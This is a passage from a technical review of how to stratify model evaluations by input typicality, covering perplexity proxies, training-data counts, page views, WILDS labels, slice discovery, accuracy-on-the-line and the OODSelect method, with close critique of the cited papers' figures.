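*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) provides one piece of evidence for the proxy. It used a small decision tree to predict which answers from RedPajama-INCITE 7B, a model with public training data, were wrong. The tree was right on 77.3% of held-out cases when it used only the log-probabilities of the tokens, and on 78.1% when it also used counts of word sequences from the training data, with a spread of 2.6 points around each figure. The counts added almost nothing to the probabilities, partly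 because many sequences of four or more words never occurred in the training data.

Perplexities from different models are hard to compare because each model splits text into tokens differently. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish models, therefore also reports perplexity per character and per word. In its results, instruction tuning slightly raised perplexity on ordinary text, probably because the tuned model had adapted to chat-formatted text. If a developer publishes both tuned and untuned versions of a model, the untuned one is likely to be better for scoring typicality.

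### "LLM Knowledge is Brittle"

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar statements were. They tested whether a model's internal separation of true from false statements depends on familiar wording. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and four datasets of true and false statements, three of which they made by joining exam-style questions to candidate answers. They altered the statements by adding up to five typos, inserting a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters, rearranging the word order to sound like Yoda, or translating the text into French or Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value.

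For each altered version of a dataset, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. A third method, P(True), asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. Because they trained new classifiers on every version, a lower AUC means the activations themselves separated true from false less well.

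On the simplest dataset, True-False, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B with the original wording. The AUC fell as average perplexity rose on all four datasets. It fell about as fast on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark run.

The paper describes this decline as consistent across models, but its tables show an exception. On True-False, the slope of AUC against perplexity is close to zero for Gemma 3 4B (−0.07), compared with −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. The slopes are also hard to compare. The paper calls them standardised, but if both variables were standardised, a regression with one predictor couldn't give a slope outside the range −1 to 1. The slopes probably depend on how widely each model's perplexities range. If so, a model whose perplexity rises sharply after a few typos would look robust.

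Haller and colleagues checked the proxy against Dolma, the public corpus used to train the OLMo models. For each statement, they counted how often each six-token sequence occurs in Dolma, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. The correlation between perplexity and this log average was −0.69, so more familiar text tended to have lower perplexity. One appendix names OLMo 2 as the model for this check, while another gives perplexities from the older OLMo 7B Instruct.

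That figure comes from only 12 points, each an average over one version of the True-False dataset. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to −0.9. An evaluator also needs the proxy to work on single inputs, but dataset averages can correlate strongly even when the scores of individual statements barely correlate.

The team then repeated the main analysis on OLMo 7B Instruct with counts in place of perplexity. Both methods again separated true from false statements less well when the text was less familiar, with slopes of 0.36 for P(True) and 0.91 for the neural network. The slopes are positive because a high count means familiar text. OLMo's decline was shallower with counts than with perplexity, where its slopes were −0.54 and −1.37. The team concludes that the decline is steeper with counts, but they compare against the perplexity slopes for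 Llama 3.1 8B, −0.64 and −0.46.

The decline appears with either measure, but thin coverage may not be the only cause. A typo in a name can remove the information needed to judge a statement, and punctuation every five characters would slow a human reader too. Translation is a particular problem for perplexity because it lowered the AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity. An evaluator who relied on perplexity would have rated the French and Spanish statements as typical.

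In the paper's results for individual MMLU subjects, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy averages 54% in the eight subjects with the lowest perplexity and 71% in the eight with the highest. The low-perplexity subjects include mathematics, physics, statistics and law, where formulas and long passages are easy to predict token by token but the questions are hard. Their statements are also longer on average than those in any of the high-perplexity subjects, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because the model has more context for each token. Stratifying MMLU by perplexity would therefore suggest that this model does better on less familiar material.

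### Grouping a model's inputs by its own perplexity

If an evaluator sorts inputs by a model's own perplexity, finding that the same model does worst on the high-perplexity group is close to circular. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the question, and the same weights produce the answers that determine the error rate. Anything that makes the model weak on a text can raise both perplexity and error rate, even if the training data covered every input equally well. The overlap is greatest when the perplexity includes the answer options and the benchmark also picks the model's answer by comparing those options' probabilities.

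Izzo's comparison of training runs shows how this could happen. Two small Pythia models with the same training data made quite different predictions. Scoring each run with its own perplexity would put the inputs it happened to do badly on in its "atypical" stratum, even though the training data covered them equally in both runs. The two runs would also have different strata, so their scores on atypical inputs wouldn't be comparable.

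When the training data are closed, evaluators can score the inputs with a different model, ideally one that isn't under test and has public training data. The strata are then the same for every tested model. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) gives an example from translation between English and Yoruba, a West African language, where the scorer was a simple model of five-word sequences trained on the same text as the translation systems. Its perplexity was a better guide to translation quality than vocabulary coverage, the share of test words that occur in the training data. Coverage correlated only weakly with quality, at 0.15 for English and 0.28 for Yoruba.

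Scoring typicality with a separate model keeps the tested model's idiosyncrasies out of the strata, but it doesn't separate typicality from difficulty. Tangled grammar, for example, will raise both models' perplexity. The scorer may also have been trained on different data, and the more the two training sets differ, the less accurately its strata reflect what is typical for the tested model. These problems matter little if the aim is only to predict errors, since the tested model's own perplexity may well be the better predictor.

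### When high likelihood isn't typical

Perplexity can be a misleading measure of typicality even when the scorer models the training data perfectly. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are 17 trillion sequences with ten tails, and all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. In the same way, a line that repeats one word can have a lower perplexity than nearly everything in a training corpus and still be very unusual there.

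The best-known failure of this kind involves images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, describe a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When a photograph of a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the model gave the house number a higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs.

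They explain such reversals with an identity. Let P be the distribution of the normal data, Q that of the outliers, and M the model's estimate of P. H is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The average log-likelihood of normal data minus that of outliers is:

gap = KL(Q, M) − KL(P, M) + H(Q) − H(P)

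If the model is perfect, M equals P and the second term is zero. The gap is then negative whenever H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q, P). This happens when the outliers are much less varied than the normal data but not too far from it. Pictures of house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so they can get higher likelihoods even though the model wasn't trained on any.

A proposed remedy is the typicality test, which uses "typical" in this narrower sense. It measures how far an input's negative log-likelihood is from the average over the training data:

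score = |−log p(x) − average of −log p over the training data|

A high score marks an input as an anomaly, whether it is too surprising or not surprising enough. If we use the true average for the coin, a sequence with ten tails scores 0 and one with no tails scores 22.

Kim, Phee and Yoon compared this test with plain likelihood on 47 datasets of tabular data, such as medical measurements and network records. For each dataset, they trained a normalizing flow, a type of model that can compute exact likelihoods, on half of the normal cases and tried to pick out the anomalies in the remaining data. Plain likelihood did better, with an average AUC of 0.858 against 0.818 for the typicality test. On average, it also beat all 13 other detectors in the study. The settings were tuned only for plain likelihood, which may explain part of the difference.

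Plain likelihood scored anomalies as more likely than normal cases more often than not on only one dataset, "yeast", where the typicality test improved on it by about 8%. On the others, few anomalies seem to have had suspiciously high likelihoods, so the test mostly penalised the most ordinary normal cases. Kim, Phee and Yoon attribute this to tables having fewer and less correlated features than images. When they reduced images to fewer independent components, the reversal became less severe. For a model of CIFAR-100 photographs tested against images of house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30.

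Text is more like images than tables in these respects, because a passage has many tokens and neighbouring tokens depend heavily on each other. The success of plain likelihood on tables is therefore weak evidence that perplexity will work on prompts. An evaluator can at least read the lowest-perplexity inputs before calling them the most typical.

### Counting in a different corpus

Many developers train on overlapping crawls of the web, so counts from a public corpus may roughly match those in a closed one. He, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, using facts that can be stated in either order. For example, Diego Maradona is a sibling of Raul Maradona, and Raul is a sibling of Diego, but Diego's name is far more common in text. They counted names in Dolma, a public corpus, and asked models to confirm such facts in both orders.

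OLMo 2 32B did better with the common name first. For marriages between someone with at least 100,000 mentions and someone with at most 1,000, it confirmed 71% of the facts with the common name first and 45% with the rare name first. When both names were common, the difference disappeared. The team then applied the same Dolma counts to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose training data are undisclosed, and found the same pattern. In the rarest band of sibling facts, both models confirmed over 1.2 times as many facts with the common name first as with it second.

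This supports using a public corpus to separate very common names from very rare ones. Finer distinctions are riskier because public corpora differ from one another. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on word frequencies, the cross-entropy of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 11.2 bits with the corpus FineWeb-Edu and 11.6 with C4. Their largest models scored 74% on ARC-Easy after training on FineWeb-Edu and 61% after training on C4. An evaluator who doesn't know which public corpus the closed one resembles can count occurrences in both and check how many inputs fall in the same stratum.

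If the developer has published a model's weights, an evaluator may be able to use them to estimate counts in the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they tried to approximate the model's computation with a linear function from the internal representation of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", to that of the object, such as "trumpet". The approximation worked consistently once the pairs in a relation occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, and about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B.

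They then trained a regression to predict a term's training count from how well the linear function worked. It did much better than a regression on only log-probabilities and task accuracy, and it still had low error on a model trained on a different corpus. The method gives only approximate ranges, and only for terms that belong to a relation of this kind.

### Wikipedia page views

Page views are free and easy to look up, and well-known things presumably appear in more documents. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared them with counts from the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training corpus. They sampled people, places, organisations, artworks and products, and kept the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent of each. They counted page views only up to the end of 2024, the corpus's cut-off date, since later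 news can make a name popular without affecting the training data. They also had the models judge which of two entities was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. The rank correlations with the training counts, averaged over the five types, were:

| Entities | Wikipedia page views | Judgements by OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Rarest 200 of each type | 0.10 | 0.31 |
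| Most frequent 200 of each type | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The sampling could account for nearly all of the strong correlation across all entities. If page views ranked every frequent entity above every rare one but ordered the entities within each half at random, the rank correlation would still be 0.75. For rare people and places, the correlation was about zero, so page views can separate frequent entities from rare ones but are nearly useless for ranking rare entities against each other.

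This matters because most entities are rare. In the annotated pretraining corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), only about 13,000 of 7.3 million entities have more than 1,000 hyperlinked mentions, while about 3.2 million have between one and ten. Splitting a long list of rare entities into several strata by page views would sort them almost at random.

The model's own judgements followed the counts more closely than page views did, at least for the larger model. Using those judgements to stratify a test of the same model would bring back the circularity, although a second model could supply them instead. Even the counts are incomplete, because they cover only the pretraining stages and the tested models were also instruction-tuned.

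Agreement between two proxies is weaker evidence than agreement between a proxy and counts from training data. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 (range 0.51 to 0.85) between page views and the log-probabilities that 22 models assigned to entity names. Neither quantity is a training-data count, so the correlation can't show how well either one tracks coverage.

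### Dates and languages

A text written after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, for which they collected 15,000 questions posted to the Reddit forum AskReddit in September 2025. They had four open models answer the questions and compared the answers with summaries of the human replies. After they removed refusals, the average cosine similarity was above 99% for every model.

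But a question can be new without being unusual. People ask AskReddit for opinions and stories, and many of the September questions probably resembled thousands of earlier ones. The models also all scored between 99.1% and 99.5% on the similarity measure, so it might not have detected a real drop in quality. A date works better for questions whose answers have changed since the cut-off. To find out whether recency itself lowers performance, an evaluator needs older questions of the same kind for comparison.

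The amount of text that exists in a language is also easy to find, for example from the language statistics of a public web crawl. However, it gives every input in a language the same score, even though coverage varies a great deal within a language. In the English–Yoruba study, adding one small but varied dataset to the scorer's training text cut perplexity by 66% on Yoruba text about information technology and by 1% on English text from books.

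A model may also be unable to use all its knowledge in a language, even one with a large amount of text. French and Spanish are among the best-covered languages on the web, but translation into them still weakened the separation of true from false in Haller and colleagues' experiments. Errors by the translation software could be part of the reason. Conversely, the best coverage of a Yoruba proverb or a local election may be in Yoruba, even though the web has far more English. Reporting results for each language separately is safer than treating the amount of text in a language as a typicality score for every input in that language.

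## Grouping inputs by known shift or by where models fail

An evaluator can also form strata without a typicality score. Many datasets have labels that record where each example came from, such as the hospital that took a scan, and the evaluator can group examples by these labels. If there are no useful labels, the evaluator can search the test results for groups on which models do badly. A search can find groups that the people who collected the data didn't label, but because it uses the results to define the groups, some of the weak groups it finds will be due to chance.

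### Labels attached to the data

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, brought together datasets in which such labels mark real differences between sources. Four of them come up often in work on distribution shift:

| Dataset | Task | Grouping label | How the test data differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify the animal in a camera-trap photo | Camera | Cameras absent from training |
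| FMoW | Classify a satellite image | Region and year | Images from 2016–2018, after training on 2002–2013 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue in part of a slide | Hospital | A hospital absent from training |
| CivilComments | Judge whether an online comment is toxic | Demographic group | A different mix of groups |

The usual score for FMoW is accuracy on the worst-performing region, so its headline number is already the score of one stratum.

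The evaluator can fix these strata before running any model, and they match practical questions. A hospital considering a tumour detector, for example, wants to know how it performs at hospitals that supplied no training data. But this method groups inputs as if everything under a label were equally unfamiliar. A new camera may take a daylight photo of a bobcat in the middle of the frame that resembles hundreds of training photos, and an infrared photo of a bobcat behind a branch that resembles none. Cameras also differ in angle, lighting and background, so a low score for one camera doesn't show which difference caused it.

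### Criteria for out-of-context images

*Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) gives a general method that covers these benchmarks and many others. The evaluator picks some recorded information about each example, writes a yes-or-no rule based on it, and keeps only the test examples that satisfy the rule. For iWildCam, the rule is that the camera isn't one of the 245 used in training. The rule could also be a cut-off on a typicality score.

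They applied two rules of their own to COCO, a large set of photos of everyday scenes. Annotators had outlined the objects and backgrounds in each photo and written five captions for it. This gave 171 tasks, each of which was to decide whether a particular thing, such as a car or a bowl, is in the photo.

One rule relies on objects that usually accompany the target. For a target Y and another object C, Madras and Zemel take the training photos that contain Y and compute:

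A(C, Y) = average of [area of C − area of Y]

C counts as a context cue for Y if, on average, it covers more of the image than Y does by at least 5% of the image. For example, roads are a cue for cars, and grass is a cue for cows. A *hard positive* is a photo that contains the target but almost none of its cues, and a *hard negative* is a photo that contains a prominent cue but not the target.

The other rule uses the overall content of the scene. Madras and Zemel averaged the embeddings of each photo's captions, then measured the cosine similarity between that average and the average for training photos that contain the target. A photo with the target but a low similarity is a hard positive, and a photo without the target but with a high similarity is a hard negative. Unlike most typicality scores used on language models, this one takes the label into account. If the target is a bowl, for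 example, the rule measures how typical a photo is of scenes with bowls, then checks whether the photo contains one.

The two rules pick out different photos. Under the object rule, the inside of an aeroplane cabin is a hard positive for "airplane" because the photo shows no sky. Under the caption rule, a paper plate on a desk is a hard negative for "bowl" because the scene looks like one that would have a bowl. On nearly all of the 171 tasks, both rules selected photos with a higher average loss than other photos with the same answer. Madras and Zemel built their published test sets from the 12 tasks with the largest gaps under the object rule, so the gaps in those sets are larger than usual.

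### Searching for weak groups

Slice discovery is the general name for searching a test set for groups, or slices, on which a model does badly. The simplest kind of search works through combinations of recorded attributes. Suppose a chest X-ray test set records each patient's sex, one of five age bands and one of four scanner types, and the model is wrong on 10% of all images. The search goes as follows:

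1. Compute the error rate for each of the 11 groups defined by one attribute, such as women or the over-70s.
2. Do the same for the 38 groups defined by two attributes and the 40 defined by all three.
3. Discard groups with too few images to give a reliable error rate.
4. Test whether each remaining group's error rate is higher than the overall rate by more than chance would explain, and list the worst.

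Say the search finds 200 images of women over 70 taken on a portable scanner, with an error rate of 20%. If the true rate for this group were 10%, the standard error would be about 2 points, so a 10-point gap would be very unlikely. Smaller gaps need more caution because, with 89 groups and a 5% significance level, the search would flag four or five groups on average even if the model were equally accurate on all of them.

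Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, point out that established tools such as Slice Finder, SSD++ and DivExplorer rely on recorded attributes or similar grouping cues. These tools therefore can't find a group that nobody recorded, such as the pneumothorax cases without a chest drain that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found by examining the model's errors.

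Evaluators can also group images by the model's own uncertainty. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) introduces a confusion score based on the probabilities a model gives each class. Groups with higher scores had higher error rates, and datasets from new sources had more images in those groups. Much of the loss in accuracy came from a change in the pooling formula's weights. But grouping by a model's own predictions is partly circular, as is grouping by perplexity.

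### Accuracy on the line

The groups described so far are those on which a given model does badly. Strata matter even more if they change which of several models is best, as happened with the two models in the first table of the opening section. An influential finding about accuracy on in-distribution data (from the same source as the training data) and out-of-distribution data (from a different source) suggests that this is rare.

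Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They tested each model on data from the training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted one accuracy against the other after a probit transform. The transform replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2.

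On most pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a rising straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and tested on a later reconstruction of it, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. The figure was 98.4% on FMoW, even though the test images came from later years. On iWildCam it was 88% for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% for models trained from scratch. Models mostly kept their order on the new data, but they usually lost accuracy, which put the line below the diagonal.

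Miller and colleagues show how this could arise with a simplified case. Two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α, multiplies their width by γ, and tilts the line between the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, this gives:

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

The error in the approximation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on the old data gets about 87.5% on the new data, and a model with 80% gets about 72%, so the better model stays ahead. The result requires the direction of the tilt to be independent of the models. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction, the relationship can fail to hold.

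Miller and colleagues say that if accuracy on the line holds for the shifts a developer expects, the developer can choose the best model for new data by choosing the best one on the old data. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, other researchers have often gone further and taken accuracy on the line as evidence that spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. A spurious correlation is a pattern that improves a model's accuracy on its training distribution but lowers it elsewhere, such as grass in the background of most cow pictures. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on such patterns, the ones that relied on them most would do best on the old data and worst on the new, and the line would slope downwards.

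Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports the opposite reading, from earlier work by Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo. They argue that a benchmark with accuracy on the line lacks spurious correlations that hurt models on the new data, so it can't be used to test whether a model would withstand them. On this view, the rising line reflects which benchmarks people have built.

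Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. For CIFAR-10 images with ordinary random noise, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation.

### Cases where the line slopes down

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked at Camelyon17 more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, higher accuracy at the training hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one, although the range of accuracies was narrow.

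To widen the range, they jointly trained sets of 24 last layers, with a penalty for relying on the same features. It then became obvious that accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the old ones, then peaked and fell.

Teney and colleagues also showed how an evaluator could miss this. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy on the old data and varied accuracy on the new. Studies that discard every model without top in-distribution accuracy can miss the pattern in the same way. Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

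Their explanation uses a regression in which some features have the same relation to the answer everywhere, and others have a relation that changes with the source. Adding a feature whose relation changes lowers the loss on the old data, but raises it on the new data if the relation has changed enough. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to turn the correlation negative.

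These results concern whole test sets, and a rising trend for a whole set could hide a falling one for part of it. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) gave an early sign of this with CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of images on which classifiers with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to do worse.

### How OODSelect works

Salaudeen and colleagues developed a general method, OODSelect, for finding such subsets. It starts from a collection of between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, all trained on the same in-distribution data but varying in architecture, pretraining and settings. The team tested every model on every out-of-distribution example and recorded the results in a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each example. An entry is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong.

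A small invented matrix shows what the method looks for:

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Correct on examples 1–7 | Correct on examples 8–10 | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 70% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 80% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 90% | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Accuracy over all ten examples is perfectly correlated with in-distribution accuracy, but on examples 8 to 10 the correlation is perfectly negative. The pooled result hides this because the other seven examples outweigh these three.

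With ten examples it is easy to try every possible subset, but with 70,000 it is impossible. OODSelect therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise:

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ × (S − Σsⱼ)²

Here corr is the Pearson correlation across models, computed on probit-transformed accuracies. It is 1 for points on a rising line and −1 for points on a falling one. S is the number of examples the user wants, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer. By the end, most weights should be close to 0 or 1, and the examples with weights near 1 form the subset. The user repeats this for different values of S to find how large a subset can be before the reversal disappears.

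With so many possible subsets, an optimiser could easily find one that happens to reverse the order of a particular set of models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore divided the models at random into three parts. They used 60% to choose the examples, 20% to pick the best settings and the last 20% to measure the correlation they report.

### The size of the reversed subsets

The team counts a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset that met this threshold in each dataset. It also gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers because it depends only on the order of the models.

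| New data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Pearson, all examples | Pearson, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photos from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
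| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, photos from a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray task was to decide whether an image shows any abnormal finding. The training images came from four public datasets and the new images from a fifth. The paper's plot gives correlations of 0.86 for all images and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000, while its full results table gives 0.85 and −0.46. Both show a reversal, but the negative correlation is moderate at this subset size. It was nearly perfect (−0.99) at 30,000 images and had disappeared (−0.02) at 60,000.

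PACS hardly reverses. Its rank correlation is positive for every subset of 50 sketches or more, which suggests that the small negative Pearson values come from a few outlying models. The same seems true of hospital 5 at the size in the table. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions are unchanged under rank correlation. This holds for the chest X-rays and the online comments, but not for every dataset.

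### Random and difficult subsets

A reversed subset would be less interesting if any subset of that size reversed, or if the method had merely collected the most difficult examples. Salaudeen and colleagues checked both possibilities at each size. These are the Pearson correlations for chest X-rays:

| Images selected | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
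| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set, except that the values were noisier in very small subsets. This rules out sub-sampling as the cause.

The paper describes the correlation for the most misclassified examples as near zero. That holds for the smaller subsets, but many of their values are exactly 0.00, probably because every model got all of those images wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. The comparison at 30,000 images is more informative because the correlation is weakly positive for the most misclassified images and almost −1 for the ones OODSelect chose. Difficulty alone doesn't explain a difference that large. The result is less clear on Camelyon17's hospital 5, where the rank correlation is −0.74 for the 2,500 most misclassified examples and 0.26 for the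 OODSelect subset.

At 55,000 images, the three columns cover largely the same images. Any two subsets of 55,000 drawn from 71,433 share at least 38,567, so OODSelect reversed the correlation mainly by choosing which 16,433 images to leave out.

### Distance does not find the reversal

For the remaining control, which bears directly on typicality, Salaudeen and colleagues embedded the images with CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space, and selected the new examples farthest from the training distribution. If the reversed subsets consisted of atypical inputs, this method should have found them. But the correlations were often positive, and sometimes stronger than for random selection. With ten PACS sketches, for example, the correlation was 0.52 for the distance method, 0.37 for random selection and −0.48 for OODSelect.

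Stratifying by distance could therefore mislead an evaluator who is comparing models. Accuracy may well fall from the most typical stratum to the least typical, which is useful to know. But a model that is more accurate in every stratum is not necessarily the better choice for every kind of input. There could be thousands of inputs on which it does worse, spread across the strata and outnumbered in each.

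This is probably because distance is measured without using labels, as with the post containing "sick" in the opening section. If most training pictures of cows include grass, a camel on grass may count as fairly typical, but the models that have learned the background best are the most likely to call it a cow.

A score that uses labels might do better. Madras and Zemel's caption rule would flag the camel on grass as a hard negative for "cow", because the image resembles scenes with cows but contains no cow. An evaluator could do the same with any embedding by comparing each test input with training inputs of its own class and of the other classes. The control in the OODSelect paper did not use labels, so it doesn't rule this out.

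The control also gives only limited evidence about distance in general. It used one embedding, from a model trained mainly on ordinary web images, which may not represent the differences that matter in X-rays or tissue slides. The paper reports very few numbers for the control, and the PACS comparison uses ten images from the dataset with the weakest reversal. In Terra Incognita, the images OODSelect picked included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those it left out included centred bobcats in daylight. Most people would call the hidden animals less typical. A distance based on visibility and lighting might have found some of them, even though a general-purpose one did not.

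### How far the selection explains the result

OODSelect selects examples to make the correlation negative, so a negative correlation isn't surprising in itself. Miller and colleagues' theory also predicts that the linear relationship can fail if someone who knows the models chooses the shift, and the optimiser does roughly this by selecting examples based on the models' results.

Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a large reversed subset need not exist, and PACS is an example of a dataset without one. They also prove that adding one example to a large subset can change the correlation only slightly, so a reversal over thousands of examples requires many of them to shift the correlation in the same direction. The reversal also appears in models that were not used to select the subset. When they used entirely different architecture families for selection and testing, the effect on chest X-rays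 weakened but did not disappear.

The held-out models are good evidence that the reversal isn't an accident of the models used to select the images. Better models trained on these data do tend to get some of these X-rays wrong. But the correlation comes from the same images that the optimiser chose, with no held-out examples. OODSelect also gives no rule for deciding whether a new X-ray belongs with them, so an evaluator can't use it to forecast how many of next month's patients will fall in the reversed group.

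The size of a subset also overstates how many examples reverse. In the invented matrix, suppose that all four models get one of examples 1 to 7 right and that Model A alone misses two of the others. Adding these three to examples 8 to 10 gives a subset of six, on which the models get 4, 5, 4 and 3 right. The correlation is still −0.63, so 60% of the examples form a "reversed" subset although better models do worse on only three of them. Searching for the largest subset with a correlation below a threshold encourages this padding. Padding would weaken the correlation, as happens between 30,000 X-rays (−0.99) and 55,000 (−0.46).

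Label errors can also cause a reversal, without any spurious correlation. If an X-ray of a healthy chest is mislabelled "finding", a model that guesses will match the label half the time, while a good model will predict "no finding" and be marked wrong. Mislabelled images therefore look just like images on which a shortcut misleads models. Salaudeen and colleagues think the comparison with the most misclassified examples rules out general difficulty, including uniform label noise, but those examples had correlations as low as −0.44 in the chest X-rays. Label errors alone seem unlikely to explain a subset of tens of thousands of images. Radiologists could relabel a sample of the selected images to find out how much label errors contribute.

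It has proved difficult to describe what the selected examples have in common. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, so the method selects many of the same examples each time. The selected chest X-rays differ from the full set in patients' sex and race, and in how many show support devices or have the label "Pleural Other" (a category for less common conditions of the lung lining). According to the paper, 68% of the selected images have this label, compared with 61% of all images. These figures are puzzling because 39% of the selected images count as "No Finding", so some must be in both categories. The team also had language and vision models describe the subsets, but the results were inconsistent, and one description for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

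Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on the tasks. These models' accuracies on the in-distribution data and on the selected examples were positively correlated, and the weakest correlation was 0.62 on VLCS and 0.94 on the chest X-rays. So it is not true of every kind of model that higher in-distribution accuracy comes with lower accuracy on the selected examples.

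The team warns against taking this as evidence that vision-language models are robust. These models did not learn from the in-distribution training set, so both sets of images may be equally new to them, or equally familiar if both were in their pretraining data. The same reasoning limits the use of the published subsets. They show where models trained on images from certain hospitals or cameras fail, but they may not be difficult in the same way for a general-purpose model. Evaluating such a model would require repeating the search with many models that share its training data, which few people outside a large developer could do.

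Another objection is that a correlation that holds across all the new data isn't really spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that some harmful patterns, such as the association between occupation and gender, are common in both the training and the test data. A model that relies on them will do well on average and still fail the people who don't fit them. This is a good reason to examine subsets, even for someone who doubts that these particular ones all reflect shortcuts. In one version of the abstract, accuracy on the line "is often an artifact" of pooling dissimilar examples, while in the version in the conference's record it "can be" one. The paper's evidence better supports "can be".

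### Claims about the "worst" model

The press account went further than either abstract. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The two percentages match the sizes that the paper lists for the largest reversed subsets of PACS and of the chest X-rays. (55,000 of 71,433 is in fact 77%.)

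But those subsets only had to reach a correlation of −0.3, which is far too weak to put the best model last. On the 250 PACS sketches behind the 6%, the rank correlation was positive, so models that did better on the training distribution still tended to do better on the sketches. On the 55,000 X-rays, the rank correlation was −0.32, which allows many exceptions. The claim is much closer to the truth for a smaller set of 40,000 X-rays (56% of the total), where the rank correlation was −0.98 and the order of the models was almost exactly reversed.

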